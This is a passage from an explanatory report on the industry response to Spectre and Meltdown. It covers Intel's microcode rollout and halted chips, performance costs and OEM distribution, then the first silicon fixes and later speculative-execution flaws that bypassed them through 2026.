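| Kaby Lake (2017) | Beta | Production | Production | Production |
| Haswell (2013) | Pre-beta | Beta | Production | Production |
| Westmere EP (2010) | Planning | Pre-beta | Beta | Production |
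| Wolfdale (2008) | Planning | Planning | Planning | Stopped |

The type of chip mattered as well as its age. Updates for most of Intel's Atom chips, a separate line of low-power designs, were already in production on 8 February, and the guidance lists no withdrawn versions for them. Updates for server chips also tended to come before those for PC chips of the same generation. On 8 February, updates for the main server versions of Haswell and Ivy Bridge were in beta, while those for the main PC versions were still in pre-beta. That order makes sense, because cloud servers run code from many customers on the same hardware and were most at risk from Variant 2.

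### The chips that got no fix

The "Stopped" status in the last column of the table did not exist in March. Intel gave it to several older processor families on 2 April, meaning that it would not release microcode against Variant 2 for them. The Register counted over 230 processor models in these families, as HEXUS reports. Nearly all dated from 2007 to 2011. The exception was SoFIA, an Atom-based line that Intel had cancelled in 2016, according to AIwire's *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown* (2018).

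Intel gave three reasons and said at least one applied to each product. Some chips had circuits that made it impractical to add the new controls. Some had little commercial system software still supporting them. Customers had also told Intel that most of these products were in "closed systems", which attackers were less likely to reach.

Intel did not say which reason applied to which chip. The first reason is plausible for the oldest families on the list, Wolfdale, Yorkfield, Penryn and Harpertown, which all belong to the Core 2 generation. Intel's tables show that fixes for these families never got past the planning stage and that no other chip of that generation received one.

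That reason is much less convincing for the slightly newer Bloomfield, Clarksfield and Gulftown families. Intel had microcode for most of these chips in pre-beta testing on 6 March, and each family has a close relative that did get a fix. Gulftown, a desktop line, has the same processor identification number and platform code in Intel's table as Westmere EP, a server line. Clarksfield matches Lynnfield in the same way, and some Bloomfield chips match Nehalem EP. Intel prepares its updates for particular combinations of these codes, so the relative's update would probably have loaded on the matching chips too. These families seem to have lacked enough demand to justify more testing.

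The Gulftown case confused at least one customer. In a thread on Intel's forum, *Microcode for CPUID 206C2 (Westmere EP) not found in latest Microcode data*, a user pointed out that the guidance listed the shared number once as "Production" and once as "Stopped". The microcode file Intel published for Linux on 25 April contained nothing for either entry.

The point about closed systems is also hard to apply to the whole list. It fits Jasper Forest, which Intel made for embedded equipment, but the list also includes Core 2 Duo laptop chips and Core i7 desktop chips, which Intel had sold for ordinary PCs. Their owners still had some protection, because the decision did not affect the software defences against Variant 1 and Meltdown, and programs compiled with retpoline could avoid the worst of Variant 2.

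### How long the programme took

The lead times depend a great deal on which milestone one counts. All of them here start from Google's report on 1 June 2017.

| Milestone | Date | Days from first report |
|---|---|---|
| Intel gives third parties the first Variant 2 microcode | 24 December 2017 | 206 |
| Intel announces updates for most recent products | 4 January 2018 | 217 |
| Intel tells customers to stop deploying them | 22 January | 235 |
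| First corrected microcode, for some Skylake chips | 7 February | 251 |
| Stable microcode for Intel's current chips | 20 February | 264 |
| Microcode for all affected products of the past five years | 15 March | 287 |
| Intel finishes the older chips and stops the rest | 2 April | 305 |

The first release took about seven months, a working release for current chips took nearly nine, and the whole programme took ten. Help Net Security's *Intel will not provide Spectre/Meltdown microcode updates for some processor families* (2018) describes the programme as complete by early April for affected processors from roughly the previous nine years. Later flaws required separate rounds of microcode updates.

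The operating-system fixes for Spectre and Meltdown took about seven months, the figure usually given for the patches as a whole. Reliable microcode took longer for many chips, because the version ready after seven months was unfit to use. Nine months is therefore a better starting estimate of how soon an urgent firmware change could be running reliably.

Krzanich's pledge helps show how well a vendor can forecast its own work. Intel had been preparing for seven months when it promised to cover the last five years of products by 31 January, but it took until 15 March, 43 days longer. This was the easier part of the job, because it excluded the oldest chips and all the work OEMs had to do. By April, customers and shareholders had filed dozens of lawsuits over Intel's disclosure and handling of the flaws, according to Kovacs in *Intel Will Not Patch Spectre in Some CPUs*.

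### Other damage from the updates

Manion gave the Senate what he called a partial list of seven side effects, including the restarts. The worst came from Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008. The patch let any user take complete control of the computer, so a patched machine was in more danger from its own users than an unpatched one.

Some AMD customers' machines would not start. gHacks' *Windows Update KB4078130 deactivates Spectre Patch* (2018) reports that Microsoft stopped sending the updates to certain AMD devices after Windows 7 machines crashed. AMD's processors had resisted Meltdown in tests, so these customers needed only part of the package of fixes that was causing them trouble.

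The remaining items on Manion's list involve other companies' products. Some Lenovo computers running SUSE, a version of Linux, could become inoperable, and Dell systems behaved unpredictably. The Pulse VPN program, which connects a computer to a private network such as an employer's, could no longer connect on Windows. The incompatibility that disabled some antivirus programs could also interfere with the delivery of later security updates.

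Few of these failures would have shown up on a test bench at Intel. They came from particular combinations of processor, OEM, operating system and application, and there are far more of these than any one company can test. More time and more testers would have caught some of the failures. Releasing the updates to a small share of machines first would probably have caught others, but that is a hard choice for a vendor when the details of the attack are already public.

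### What the fixes cost in speed

Even when the updates worked, they slowed computers down. On 17 January Intel published performance results for servers with two Skylake-based Xeon Scalable processors, then its newest server chips.

| Workload on the Skylake servers | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of calculation, memory, server-side Java and energy efficiency | 0–2% |
| Simulated transactions at a brokerage firm | 4% |
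| Storage test, writing only, with the processor fully loaded | 18% less data handled |
| Storage test, 70% reading and 30% writing | 2% less data handled |
| Storage test, reading only, with the processor lightly loaded | No less data handled, but more processor time used |
| Network storage software (SPDK iSCSI) on a single core | Up to 25% |
| Storage software for virtual machines (SPDK vHost) | None |

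The losses were largest for storage and database programs, which call the kernel constantly, and smallest for programs that mostly calculate. If the processor has time to spare, as it did in the read-only test, the fixes use some of that time and the work finishes as fast as before, so the slowdown can go unnoticed.

Intel ran these tests itself, on one recent design, and published the results five days before it withdrew the microcode. It did not separate the slowdown caused by the Meltdown fix from that caused by the Variant 2 fix. Older chips without the memory-map tags could well have lost more performance. Intel also mentioned retpoline as an alternative that might slow the worst cases less.

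Most people at home would find losses of 0–2% hard to detect. But as Manion pointed out, a company whose servers are already full has to buy more to make up for any loss. It needs about 4% more servers after a 4% loss, and a third more after a 25% loss.

### From Intel to the owner

After Intel released microcode, each OEM had to build it into new firmware for each of its models, then test and publish that firmware. Owners then had to find the right file and install it. Tyson (2018), writing for HEXUS, reported that OEMs had adapted the first round of microcode for hundreds of motherboards before Intel found the fault. When Intel announced an early fix on 22 January, MCPmag (2018) wrote that relief for users would depend on how fast the OEMs could test it.

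Within ten weeks, the OEMs had to publish the first firmware, help customers go back to the old version, and publish new firmware with the corrected microcode. Dell and Lenovo were releasing new fixes by 13 March (Ferguson, 2018, *Intel, OEMs Push Out More Spectre Microcode Patches*), three weeks after Intel had released stable microcode for its current chips.

In early March Microsoft began offering Intel's microcode updates directly to users, bypassing the OEMs. Windows, like Linux, can load microcode each time it starts, so Microsoft could distribute the updates through its Update Catalog, a website for downloading individual Windows updates. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft started with Skylake, then added Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake, and later Haswell and Broadwell. The updates covered only Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016, and users had to know that the Catalog existed. Microsoft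 later revised the microcode for several of the oldest chips, including Lynnfield and Westmere EP, so the owners of those machines had to update again.

The date Intel released a working fix is much clearer than the number of computers that received it. Intel's guidance and progress reports track processor products and lack good data on how many computers were fixed. A proper count would be difficult because the microcode reached owners through many OEMs and at least two operating systems, and none of those companies had data on every installation. The count would also have to exclude Windows machines on which someone had switched the fix off and never switched it back on.

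In February, Shenoy acknowledged that research showed "frequently a substantial lag" between receiving updates and installing them, according to CRN's *Intel Releases New Spectre Microcode Updates For Skylake Processors*. By then owners had been told to install the firmware, to stop installing it and, in some cases, to remove it. Large cloud companies had staff to manage these changes, but whether an ordinary PC got the right firmware depended largely on whether its owner looked for it.

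## March 2018 to 2019: the first chips with fixes in silicon

On 15 March 2018, the day Intel said it had finished the microcode for its recent processors, Krzanich also announced that Intel had redesigned parts of its processors to separate programs more firmly from one another and from the kernel. He compared this to adding "protective walls". According to SecurityWeek's *Intel Shares Details on New CPUs With Spectre, Meltdown Protections*, the changes would protect against Variants 2 and 3. Customers would get them in the second half of 2018, in a new line of Xeon server chips, code-named Cascade Lake, and in some new 8th-generation Core chips for PCs.

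Intel and AMD both relied on software to address Variant 1. Smith (2018), in *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans*, had not expected Intel or anyone else to solve it in hardware that year, because the attack exploits such a basic part of speculative execution. Arm explains the difficulty in its *Speculative Processor Vulnerability Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). The mechanism behind Variant 1 is usually safe and is exploitable in only a very small number of places. A processor cannot distinguish a dangerous sequence of instructions from a harmless one that looks identical, so a general hardware fix would slow down both.

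### Whiskey Lake and Amber Lake

Intel launched two lines of laptop chips, Whiskey Lake and Amber Lake, on 28 August 2018. It did not mention hardware fixes at the launch, but when reporters asked, it confirmed that Whiskey Lake had some and Amber Lake had none. Whiskey Lake was the first consumer processor with a silicon fix for Meltdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Whiskey Lake Brings In-Silicon Meltdown and Foreshadow Fixes*. Laptops with the chips were due that autumn.

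Cutress (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown in Hardware*, describes Whiskey Lake as new silicon that kept the Kaby Lake design and was made with a refined version of the same manufacturing process. Intel used this revision to fix Variant 3 and L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a vulnerability related to Meltdown that had become public only that month. Intel must have finished the circuits well before then. The change that stopped Meltdown probably stopped L1TF as well, since all of Intel's first fixed chips gained both protections together.

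Variant 2 still needed microcode and operating-system support on Whiskey Lake. In March, Intel had promised that its new Core chips would protect against both variants, but they arrived on schedule with only one of the two protections. CRN's *Intel Hardware Fixes For Spectre, Meltdown & More* reports that an Intel spokesperson attributed the difference between the server and PC chips to the complexity of the flaws, and said future Core products would eventually get the Variant 2 fix.

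Amber Lake had no fixes because it used the same silicon as the previous year's Kaby Lake Refresh. Intel had picked out the chips that could run on five watts.

On 8 October 2018, Intel announced the 9th-generation Core i9-9900K, i7-9700K and i5-9600K desktop chips, which used new silicon and had the same two hardware fixes as Whiskey Lake. On the same day, sixteen months after Google's report, it also announced the Xeon W-3175X, a workstation chip that still had no fixes in silicon and relied entirely on firmware and software. Shilov (2018), in *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*, explains that some of the other chips in that round reused existing silicon, with different sorting and cache arrangements.

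Intel's laptop chips got the Variant 2 fix in a later stepping. Intel's table of affected processors, which lists each stepping separately, shows that Whiskey Lake stepping B needs microcode and software against Variant 2, while the next stepping, C, has hardware support. Amber Lake also appears under stepping C, so a later version of that line gained the fixes it lacked at launch.

This made it hard for buyers to know which fixes their chips had. Intel lists both steppings of Whiskey Lake as 8th-generation Core processors. Someone who bought an "8th Generation" laptop might have received a chip with no silicon fixes, one with a fix for Variant 3, or one with fixes for Variants 2 and 3.

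### Cascade Lake

Cascade Lake was a revision of Intel's Skylake server chip. It kept the same socket and 28-core maximum, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations* (2018). Intel also added instructions for machine learning and a new memory controller for its Optane memory modules, so the security fixes were only one reason for the new chip.

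Intel described the fixes in August 2018 at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design. Only Variant 3 and L1TF were fixed entirely in hardware. The fix for Variant 2 combined new hardware with operating-system support. The fixes for Variant 4 and Variant 3a, which lets a program read some of the processor's internal settings, still depended on firmware. Both flaws had become public in May. Cutress (2018), in *Intel at Hot Chips 2018*, remarks that firmware fixes might as well be hardware on a new machine, because they come already installed.

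Intel's table now lists more protection for Cascade Lake than the company promised at the August conference. It shows steppings 6 and 7 as unaffected by Variant 3a and as having hardware support against Variant 4. Either Intel improved the design after the conference, or it had been cautious in what it promised there.

The date Cascade Lake became available depends on the customer. *How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns* (Pressman, 2018) says that in March, Intel expected the chips in the fourth quarter of 2018. Tom's Hardware inferred that Google probably had some by August, because Google was already using Optane memory modules, which Intel's Xeon chips at the time could not support, and because Intel often sold new server chips to the largest cloud companies first. Intel had not confirmed this. The general launch was on 2 April 2019, 22 months after Google's report.

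Large cloud companies could therefore get the chips months before ordinary businesses. This order made sense for security, because cloud servers were the most exposed to Variant 2.

### What the new circuits do

Intel has published little about how it changed the circuits. Tom's Hardware thought the secrecy was reasonable, since the details could help attackers. However, the flaw itself shows what a fix for Meltdown has to do. Arm's white paper *Cache Speculation Side-channels* (2020) explains that the leak occurs only if later speculative instructions can use the forbidden value. A fixed chip therefore has to block the fetch or withhold the value from those instructions. Either change lets the operating system leave KPTI off and avoid the slowdown it causes.

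For Variant 2, Intel built "enhanced IBRS", an improved version of IBRS, the control that protects the kernel's branch predictions from ordinary programs. The operating system had to turn the microcode version on again each time the kernel took over from a program, which was slow. It can turn enhanced IBRS on once and leave it on. Because software still has to turn it on, Intel lists the fix as "Hardware + Software" in its table.

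An operating system needs to know which fixes a chip has. Otherwise it might leave the chip exposed, or slow it down with protection it no longer needs. To show this, Intel and Arm both added status bits that software can read from a special register in the processor.

| Status bit or field | Vendor | Meaning when set |
|---|---|---|
| RDCL_NO | Intel | The processor is not vulnerable to Variant 3 |
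| IBRS_ALL | Intel | The processor supports enhanced IBRS, for use against Variant 2 |
| SSB_NO | Intel | The processor is not vulnerable to Variant 4 |
| CSV2 | Arm | The processor has hardware changes against Variant 2 |
| CSV3 | Arm | The processor has hardware changes against Variant 3 |

On an Intel chip, software first runs the CPUID instruction to check whether the register exists, then reads its individual bits. According to Intel's *Processors Affected by Speculative Execution Side Channel Issues*, software should run CPUID again after loading a microcode update, because the update can add some of the controls.

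The method is less reliable inside a virtual machine, because the host computer can present its processor as a different model. In Intel's example, a Cascade Lake server presents its processor as a Skylake chip. Intel has since reserved a bit that the host can set to warn the virtual machine about a later flaw. The bits help an owner configure a machine correctly, but they have no signature, so an outside inspector who distrusted the owner would need an attestation.

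Moving fixes into hardware should also recover some speed. Intel estimated that the firmware and operating-system fixes reduced performance on its latest server chips by 3–10%, depending on the workload. Lisa Spelman, who ran Intel's Xeon business, expected the hardware fixes to "put the performance back on track", but said any comparison would be a little unfair because the new chips had other improvements (Cutress, 2018, *An Interview with Lisa Spelman, VP of Intel's DCG*). Tom's Hardware was less optimistic because Variants 1 and 2 still needed operating-system patches, and thought some data centres might see less reason to upgrade early.

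### AMD, Arm and IBM

AMD had less to fix, because Meltdown had not worked on its processors in tests and the company considered Variant 2 difficult to exploit on them. In late January 2018, when AMD reported its annual results, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had "included changes in our future processor cores, starting with our Zen 2 design" to address "potential Spectre like exploits". Dark Reading's *AMD CEO Says Zen 2 Chips Will Have Spectre Fix* has the full statement.

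Su promised only that Zen 2 would "further address" Spectre attacks, and did not say which variants the new circuits covered. In the same statement, she said AMD was working with other companies on operating-system patches for Variant 1. Some reports overstated her promise. HotHardware's *AMD Shares Slide Then Recover On Earnings Beat, Zen 2 CPUs Spectre-Proof* said that Zen 2 would not be susceptible to Spectre.

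Zen 2 was a new design. The first chips to use it, the Ryzen 3000 desktop line, went on sale on 7 July 2019, 25 months after Google's report.

Arm had a stronger reason to want hardware changes for Variant 2. It had found that retpoline did not protect Arm processors effectively, because retpoline relies on details of branch prediction that differ on Arm designs. No single alternative worked on all of them. Many had controls for clearing the branch predictor or turning it off, but these varied between designs, and Arm warned that clearing the predictor on every switch into the kernel would probably slow the machine noticeably.

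Arm revised some existing processor designs, including the Cortex-A72. A table in Arm's *Spectre-BHB* (2022) shows that the Cortex-A72's CSV2 field indicates the Variant 2 fix only from revision r1p0 onwards. Arm also says that an updated Cortex-A72 has a hardware fix for Variant 3a, although Arm believed the variant needed no software mitigation.

Arm also changed its architecture, the rules that every Arm-compatible processor follows. Version 8.5-A added the CSV2 and CSV3 fields, which let an operating system check for the fixes in the same way on any company's chip. This was particularly useful because Arm would not comment on whether its architecture partners' own designs were vulnerable.

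Arm also defined an instruction, CSDB, to help software deal with Variant 1. Suppose an untrusted program supplies a number that the kernel will use to look up an item in a list. The kernel protects itself in four steps:

1. It compares the number with the length of the list.
2. It uses a "conditional select" instruction to replace the number with zero if it is too large.
3. It runs CSDB, which stops the processor from guessing the outcome of the replacement.
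4. It looks up the item.

Even if the processor speculates past the original check, it now looks up a harmless item. Arm says this combination works on all its current and future processors. Programmers still have to find the places that need it.

IBM fixed its POWER9 server processor through a new revision, too. IBM's guide to the restrictions on an early revision, 2.1, covers Meltdown. In 2018, IBM still told owners of its larger POWER9 servers to protect them against Variants 1 to 4, in *Protecting your 9040-MR9, 9080-M9S servers against "Spectre" and "Meltdown"*. Owners could choose among three levels of protection, and several smaller models protected both the kernel and other programs by default, according to IBM's *How-to disable/enable Spectre/Meltdown mitigaton on POWER9 Systems*.

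Revision 2.3 had the new hardware for Variant 2. In April 2019, developers of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, were adding support for it using patches that IBM had identified, according to a bug report on Launchpad (2019). The patches concern the "count cache", where POWER processors store predicted destinations for indirect branches. The kernel clears this cache so that one program's branches cannot influence predictions made for another. A later Launchpad report shows that in May, the protection on a test machine with revision 2.3 was listed as "Software count cache flush (hardware accelerated)". The new hardware therefore made the software fix faster but did not replace it.

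IBM said little about what else it had changed. When the chips became available to individual buyers in November 2019, a reader of Talospace's *DD2.3 POWER9 steppings now available* (2019) asked whether there was a list of the fixes. IBM may have sold the revision in its own servers before then.

### How long silicon took

The table brings these products together. Where a product became available in stages, it gives both dates.

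| Product | First sale | Months since 1 June 2017 | Variants 1–3 fixed in silicon | New design or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Amber Lake, as launched | 28 August 2018 | 15 | None | Existing silicon |
| Intel Whiskey Lake, first stepping | 28 August 2018 | 15 | 3 | Revision |
| Intel 9th-generation Core desktop chips | October 2018 | 16 | 3 | Revision |
| Intel Cascade Lake | Planned for late 2018; general launch 2 April 2019 | 16–19; 22 | 2 (with software) and 3 | Revision |
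| AMD Zen 2 | 7 July 2019 | 25 | Changes against Spectre, variant not stated; Variant 3 did not affect AMD | New design |
| IBM POWER9 revision 2.3 | In a test machine by May 2019; individual buyers November 2019 | 23; 29 | 2 (hardware speeds up the software fix) | Revision |
| Arm Cortex-A72 r1p0 | Depends on the company making the chip | – | 2 | Revision |

Google reported Meltdown slightly later than 1 June 2017, so counting from that date makes the hardware fix look a little slower than it was. Whiskey Lake arrived 13 months after the end of July 2017.

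The common claim that the silicon fixes took "one to two generations" fits some of the products. Cascade Lake was the second generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable line, right after the vulnerable first generation. Zen 2 was two product generations after the chips AMD was selling in June 2017, because Zen+ came out in between, in April 2018.

But Whiskey Lake's fixes came without a new generation, since Intel sold it under the same 8th-generation name as chips with no fixes. POWER9 revision 2.3 and the revised Cortex-A72 also kept the names of unfixed chips. If a generation means a new design, Intel made its first fixes without a new generation, while AMD waited for its next one. Variant 1 doesn't fit the summary under any definition, because the next generations did not fix it in silicon.

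A generation is also an imprecise unit of time. Cutress says Xeon generations usually arrive 12 to 18 months apart, normally closer to 18. "One to two generations" could therefore mean anything from one year to three, which covers every date in the table. The first silicon fix for Variant 3 took 15 months to reach the market, and a server chip with hardware changes for both Variants 2 and 3 took 22 months to reach ordinary buyers.

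### Why the first fixes did not take longer

Intel saved a great deal of time by basing its first fixed chips on existing designs, because engineers could change a limited number of circuits and reuse the rest. Intel confirmed that it did this for Whiskey Lake, and it clearly did the same for Cascade Lake, given that chip's similarities to the Skylake server chip. Customers saved time too. Spelman said the testing they were already doing on Skylake servers would also prepare them for Cascade Lake. Intel's next new server design, Ice Lake, was not due until mid-2020, three years after Google's report.

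Intel also had a suitable product in development. In the August 2018 interview, Spelman said that Intel had been able to "intercept timing for Cascade Lake". Its engineers were approaching tape-in, an internal handover of finished parts of the design before the whole chip goes to the factory. Intel held back the tape-in until the security changes were ready. Spelman called the delay a "couple of weeks hit", which Intel was trying to recover later in development.

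Cutress asked whether this meant Intel had designed the fix in two weeks. Spelman replied that it "certainly took longer than that" but did not say how long. The two weeks were the delay to the product.

That work almost certainly began during the embargo, although no public source gives a starting date. Pressman reports that Intel and other chip makers had set up groups to work on fixes by early July 2017. Ronak Singhal, who oversaw the architecture of Intel's processors, held a daily conference call, sometimes two hours long, with engineers in Oregon, California, Texas and Israel. The plan from the beginning was to release software fixes and then build protection into later chips. Spelman also said Intel had begun to apply what it learned to the silicon before the flaws became public, but the wording leaves some doubt about how far the engineers had got.

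The later dates support this account. Krzanich said in January 2018 that Intel was working on chips with built-in protection, and by 15 March it had redesigned the relevant parts. Whiskey Lake went on sale in August. Since a factory needs months to make and test a new stepping, Intel had probably completed the circuits that fix Meltdown by early 2018, and is unlikely to have started them after the news broke on 3 January.

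The evidence about Intel's plans for Whiskey Lake is weaker, because Intel has not said when it decided to make the chip. But Whiskey Lake also used an improved manufacturing process and ran at higher speeds, which suggests that Intel was going to release a revised laptop chip anyway and added the fix to it.

AMD also seems to have put its fixes into a product it had already planned. It had already described the Zen 2 design as complete when Su announced the Spectre changes in January 2018, so it probably made those changes during the embargo. According to KitGuru, a roadmap that leaked in September 2017 had the first Zen 2 chips arriving in 2019, and they did. The roadmap dates from three months after AMD learned of the flaws, though, so AMD could already have changed the schedule by then. IBM's and Arm's documents show that their fixes came in revisions, but not when the design work began.

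Intel probably fixed Variant 3 (Meltdown) in hardware first because it was easier to fix. The flaw was a missing or late permission check in one part of the processor, and Intel could correct it without requiring changes to software. Branch prediction, which Variant 2 exploits, involves more of the design and is important for speed, and the Variant 2 fix also needed a control that operating systems could use. Intel's spokesperson mentioned only "complexity", so the details here are inferred.

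Cascade Lake's general launch came about 21 months after the Skylake server chips went on sale in July 2017, somewhat longer than Intel's usual 12 to 18 months. Intel responded to the emergency by adding security changes to a server chip it had already planned, rather than releasing a new one ahead of the normal cycle. The changes added perhaps two weeks to its schedule.

If Google's report had arrived after the Cascade Lake tape-in, Intel would have had to reopen a finished design, make an extra stepping, or wait for Cooper Lake, which was on its roadmap for 2019.

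## 2018 to 2026: later flaws, and how the fixes held

Intel put Cascade Lake, its first server chip with fixes in silicon, on general sale six weeks before researchers announced another large group of flaws on 14 May 2019. Some Cascade Lake processors needed a new mitigation for the new flaws. Researchers have kept finding flaws in speculative execution since then, and several attacks got past vendors' defences against Spectre and Meltdown. The table lists the findings that best test those defences.

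| Flaw | Made public | Chips affected | Earlier protection it got around | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | August 2018 | Intel | KPTI | Operating system and microcode |
| Data-sampling flaws | May 2019 | Intel, including some chips with the Meltdown fix | KPTI and the silicon fix for Meltdown | Microcode and operating system |
| Branch History Injection | March 2022 | Intel from Cascade Lake to Alder Lake; some Arm | Enhanced IBRS; Arm's hardware changes against Variant 2 | Operating system |
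| Retbleed | July 2022 | Intel Skylake to Coffee Lake; AMD Zen to Zen 2 | Retpoline | Operating system |
| Downfall | August 2023 | Intel Skylake to Ice Lake and some later chips | Fixes for the 2019 data-sampling flaws | Microcode |
| Incomplete barrier | October 2024 | Intel Golden Cove and Raptor Cove cores | IBPB | Microcode |
| Training Solo | May 2025 | Several Intel generations | Separation of the kernel's predictions from those of programs | Microcode and operating system |
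| Branch Privilege Injection | May 2025 | Intel Core from the 9th generation | Enhanced IBRS and IBPB | Microcode |
| VMScape | September 2025 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5; Intel Coffee Lake | Separation of virtual machines from their host | Operating system |
| TONTOU | August 2026 | Intel and AMD | Several defences against Variant 2 | Operating system, on AMD |
| Branch Target Reuse | September 2026 | Intel, AMD and Arm | Several defences against Variant 2 | Operating system and applications |

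### Foreshadow and the data-sampling flaws

Foreshadow, which Intel calls L1 Terminal Fault, is a close relative of Meltdown. Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, explains that certain Intel chips ignored the marker for an invalid entry in the map of addresses while speculating, so they could leak data from the cache. An operating system can avoid creating risky entries with almost no slowdown. A cloud server is harder to protect because each customer's virtual machine writes its own entries, so the host has to empty the cache before it hands the processor to a virtual machine.

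The first version of Foreshadow attacked SGX, an Intel feature that keeps chosen data secret even from the computer's owner. Researchers extracted the key that an SGX processor uses to sign attestations, which are statements that a machine is running approved software. They could then forge these statements. Many proposals for chip governance rely on attestation, which can be trusted only if that key stays secret. Researchers at KU Leuven had reported the flaw to Intel on 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown became public, so this embargo also lasted about seven months.

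In November 2018, *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* sorted the known attacks into a tree by how they worked. The researchers used gaps in the tree to find six attacks that others had overlooked. They also found that some attacks still worked on machines patched against them.

The data-sampling flaws of May 2019 leak data from several small buffers inside the processor. An attacker can't choose which address to read, which makes these flaws harder to exploit than Meltdown. Intel fixed them with a microcode update that makes an old, rarely used instruction also clear the buffers. The operating system runs this instruction every time the kernel returns control to a program. Of the Intel chips Behrens examined, Cascade Lake still needed this fix and Ice Lake did not.

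*Fallout*, one of the papers published that day, examined Intel's 9th-generation Core i9 desktop chips, which were among the first with the silicon fix for Meltdown. It reported that the fix made these chips more vulnerable to the new attack than older hardware was. The fix still protected the chips against Meltdown itself. But a silicon fix changes how a processor behaves in an unusual situation, and nobody outside the company can study that behaviour until the chip is on sale.

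Downfall, in 2023, repeated the pattern with a different internal store of data. It worked on Ice Lake even though that chip had silicon protection against the 2019 flaws. Moghimi, who discovered Downfall, writes on SIGARCH's blog that hundreds of people worked on the response, including microcode engineers, kernel developers, lawyers and press officers. The flaw stayed under embargo for almost a year, so five years of experience had evidently not made a coordinated hardware response any quicker.

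### Variant 2 returns

The industry's four main defences against Variant 2 were retpoline, IBRS, enhanced IBRS (an improved version of IBRS), and the IBPB command. Researchers have since found ways around most of them on at least some chips.

Enhanced IBRS, the silicon fix, keeps a program from planting predictions that the kernel will use. But a processor also uses a record of recently taken branches to choose a prediction, and programs could still influence that record. This flaw is called Branch History Injection. Arm describes it as similar to Variant 2 and published its own guidance for affected Arm processors. The encyclopaedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* lists four affected Intel families, starting with Cascade Lake, the first server chip to have enhanced IBRS. In the discoverers' demonstration, an ordinary program read kernel memory at 160 bytes a second on Intel's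 newest chips at the time.

That demonstration used eBPF, a Linux feature that lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel. The Hacker News reports that Intel's advice included turning eBPF off for ordinary users. In 2024 researchers showed that the attack did not need eBPF, so the first fix had blocked only one route to the flaw and left it in place for two more years. Linux developers then added code to clear the branch record.

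Retbleed, from researchers at ETH Zurich, defeated part of retpoline's protection. Google and Intel knew in 2018 that some processors fall back on the ordinary predictor when their list of return addresses runs out, and Retbleed used this in a working attack on the Linux kernel. On the affected Intel chips, Linux went back to IBRS, the microcode control that Linux developers had decided against because it was too slow. The researchers measured a slowdown of 14% with the AMD patch and 39% with the Intel patch.

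Retbleed also affected Zen 2, AMD's first design with changes against Spectre. A few months earlier, Behrens had tested a Zen 2 server with its protections off and found that a program could still steer the kernel's predictions. AMD's changes evidently hadn't removed Variant 2, although AMD had never explicitly said they would.

In one case, the fault was in the microcode itself. IBPB is supposed to erase all earlier indirect-branch predictions, but on two recent Intel core designs some survived. Even an operating system that issued the command at exactly the right moments could not have detected that it had only partly worked. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024), written by a researcher who discovered the flaw, blames "buggy microcode" and argues that such bugs are a growing problem in modern processors. Intel corrected the flaw with another microcode update.

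Three more findings followed in 2025. Training Solo showed that keeping the kernel's predictions separate from a program's is not enough, because an attacker can sometimes make the kernel itself train the predictor to guess wrongly. Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in Intel's predictor. The processor could switch from a program to the kernel before it had finished recording the program's prediction, and then label that prediction as the kernel's. Researchers at ETH Zurich used this flaw to read data at about 5.6 kilobytes a second on a fully patched machine. VMScape concerned cloud servers. According to its abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering, existing hardware protections had dealt with the most obvious way for a customer's virtual machine to manipulate its host's predictions, but several less obvious ways remained.

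### The findings of 2026

Defences against Variant 2 generally clean the branch predictor, or isolate part of it, before sensitive code uses it. Trujillo and Yan found in *TONTOU* that other activity on the processor can contaminate the predictor again between the cleaning and the use, an interval that is sometimes only a few instructions long.

The researchers' attack defeated a software defence on older Intel chips and a silicon defence on newer ones. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that the silicon defence held on one Intel generation and failed on another. Two chips whose status bits indicate the same protection can therefore differ in how well it works.

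The researchers built a complete attack only for AMD processors. It read about five bytes a second, which is far slower than Meltdown but fast enough to copy a small file. In half of the attempts, it copied the file that holds a Linux machine's scrambled administrator password.

AMD and Intel learned of the problem in early February 2026, and AMD published its advisory on 6 August. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to how Linux implements one defence. It lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors as affected, though the researchers had demonstrated the problem only on the first two. Linux users can get AMD's patch through an ordinary operating-system update. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that Intel paid the researchers a bounty and did not issue a fix. The obvious repair, a second cleaning, might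 make the attack more reliable on Intel chips, but newer ones have an instruction that appears to help.

Branch Target Reuse became public on 29 September. It concerns just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into processor instructions while it is running. Web browsers use them for scripts. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) lists browsers, language runtimes and the operating-system kernel among the targets. These compilers constantly delete old code and put new code in its place, but the processor may keep predictions that belonged to the old code.

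VUSec, the university group that discovered the flaw, used it to read Linux kernel memory on modern Intel chips at eight bytes a second despite all the enabled mitigations. The group found that an attack on Firefox was feasible but did not build a complete one. *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), VUSec's paper, reports that the chip vendors replied that their processors already have suitable controls, such as IBPB, and that software should use them. Linux and Oracle have since released mitigations. The chip vendors had divided the work with software makers in much the same way in January 2018.

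Newer chip designers have also sold processors with the 2018 flaws, even though they had eight years of published research to learn from. RISC-V is an open set of rules for processors that any company can use without buying a licence from Arm or Intel. In August 2026, researchers showed that RISC-V chips from SiFive and T-Head were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants, and they read kernel memory on one of the chips at 338 bytes a second. Software defences written for other processors do not carry over directly, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), partly because RISC-V designs vary so much and give software few ways to find out what a particular chip does. Linux has accepted some patches.

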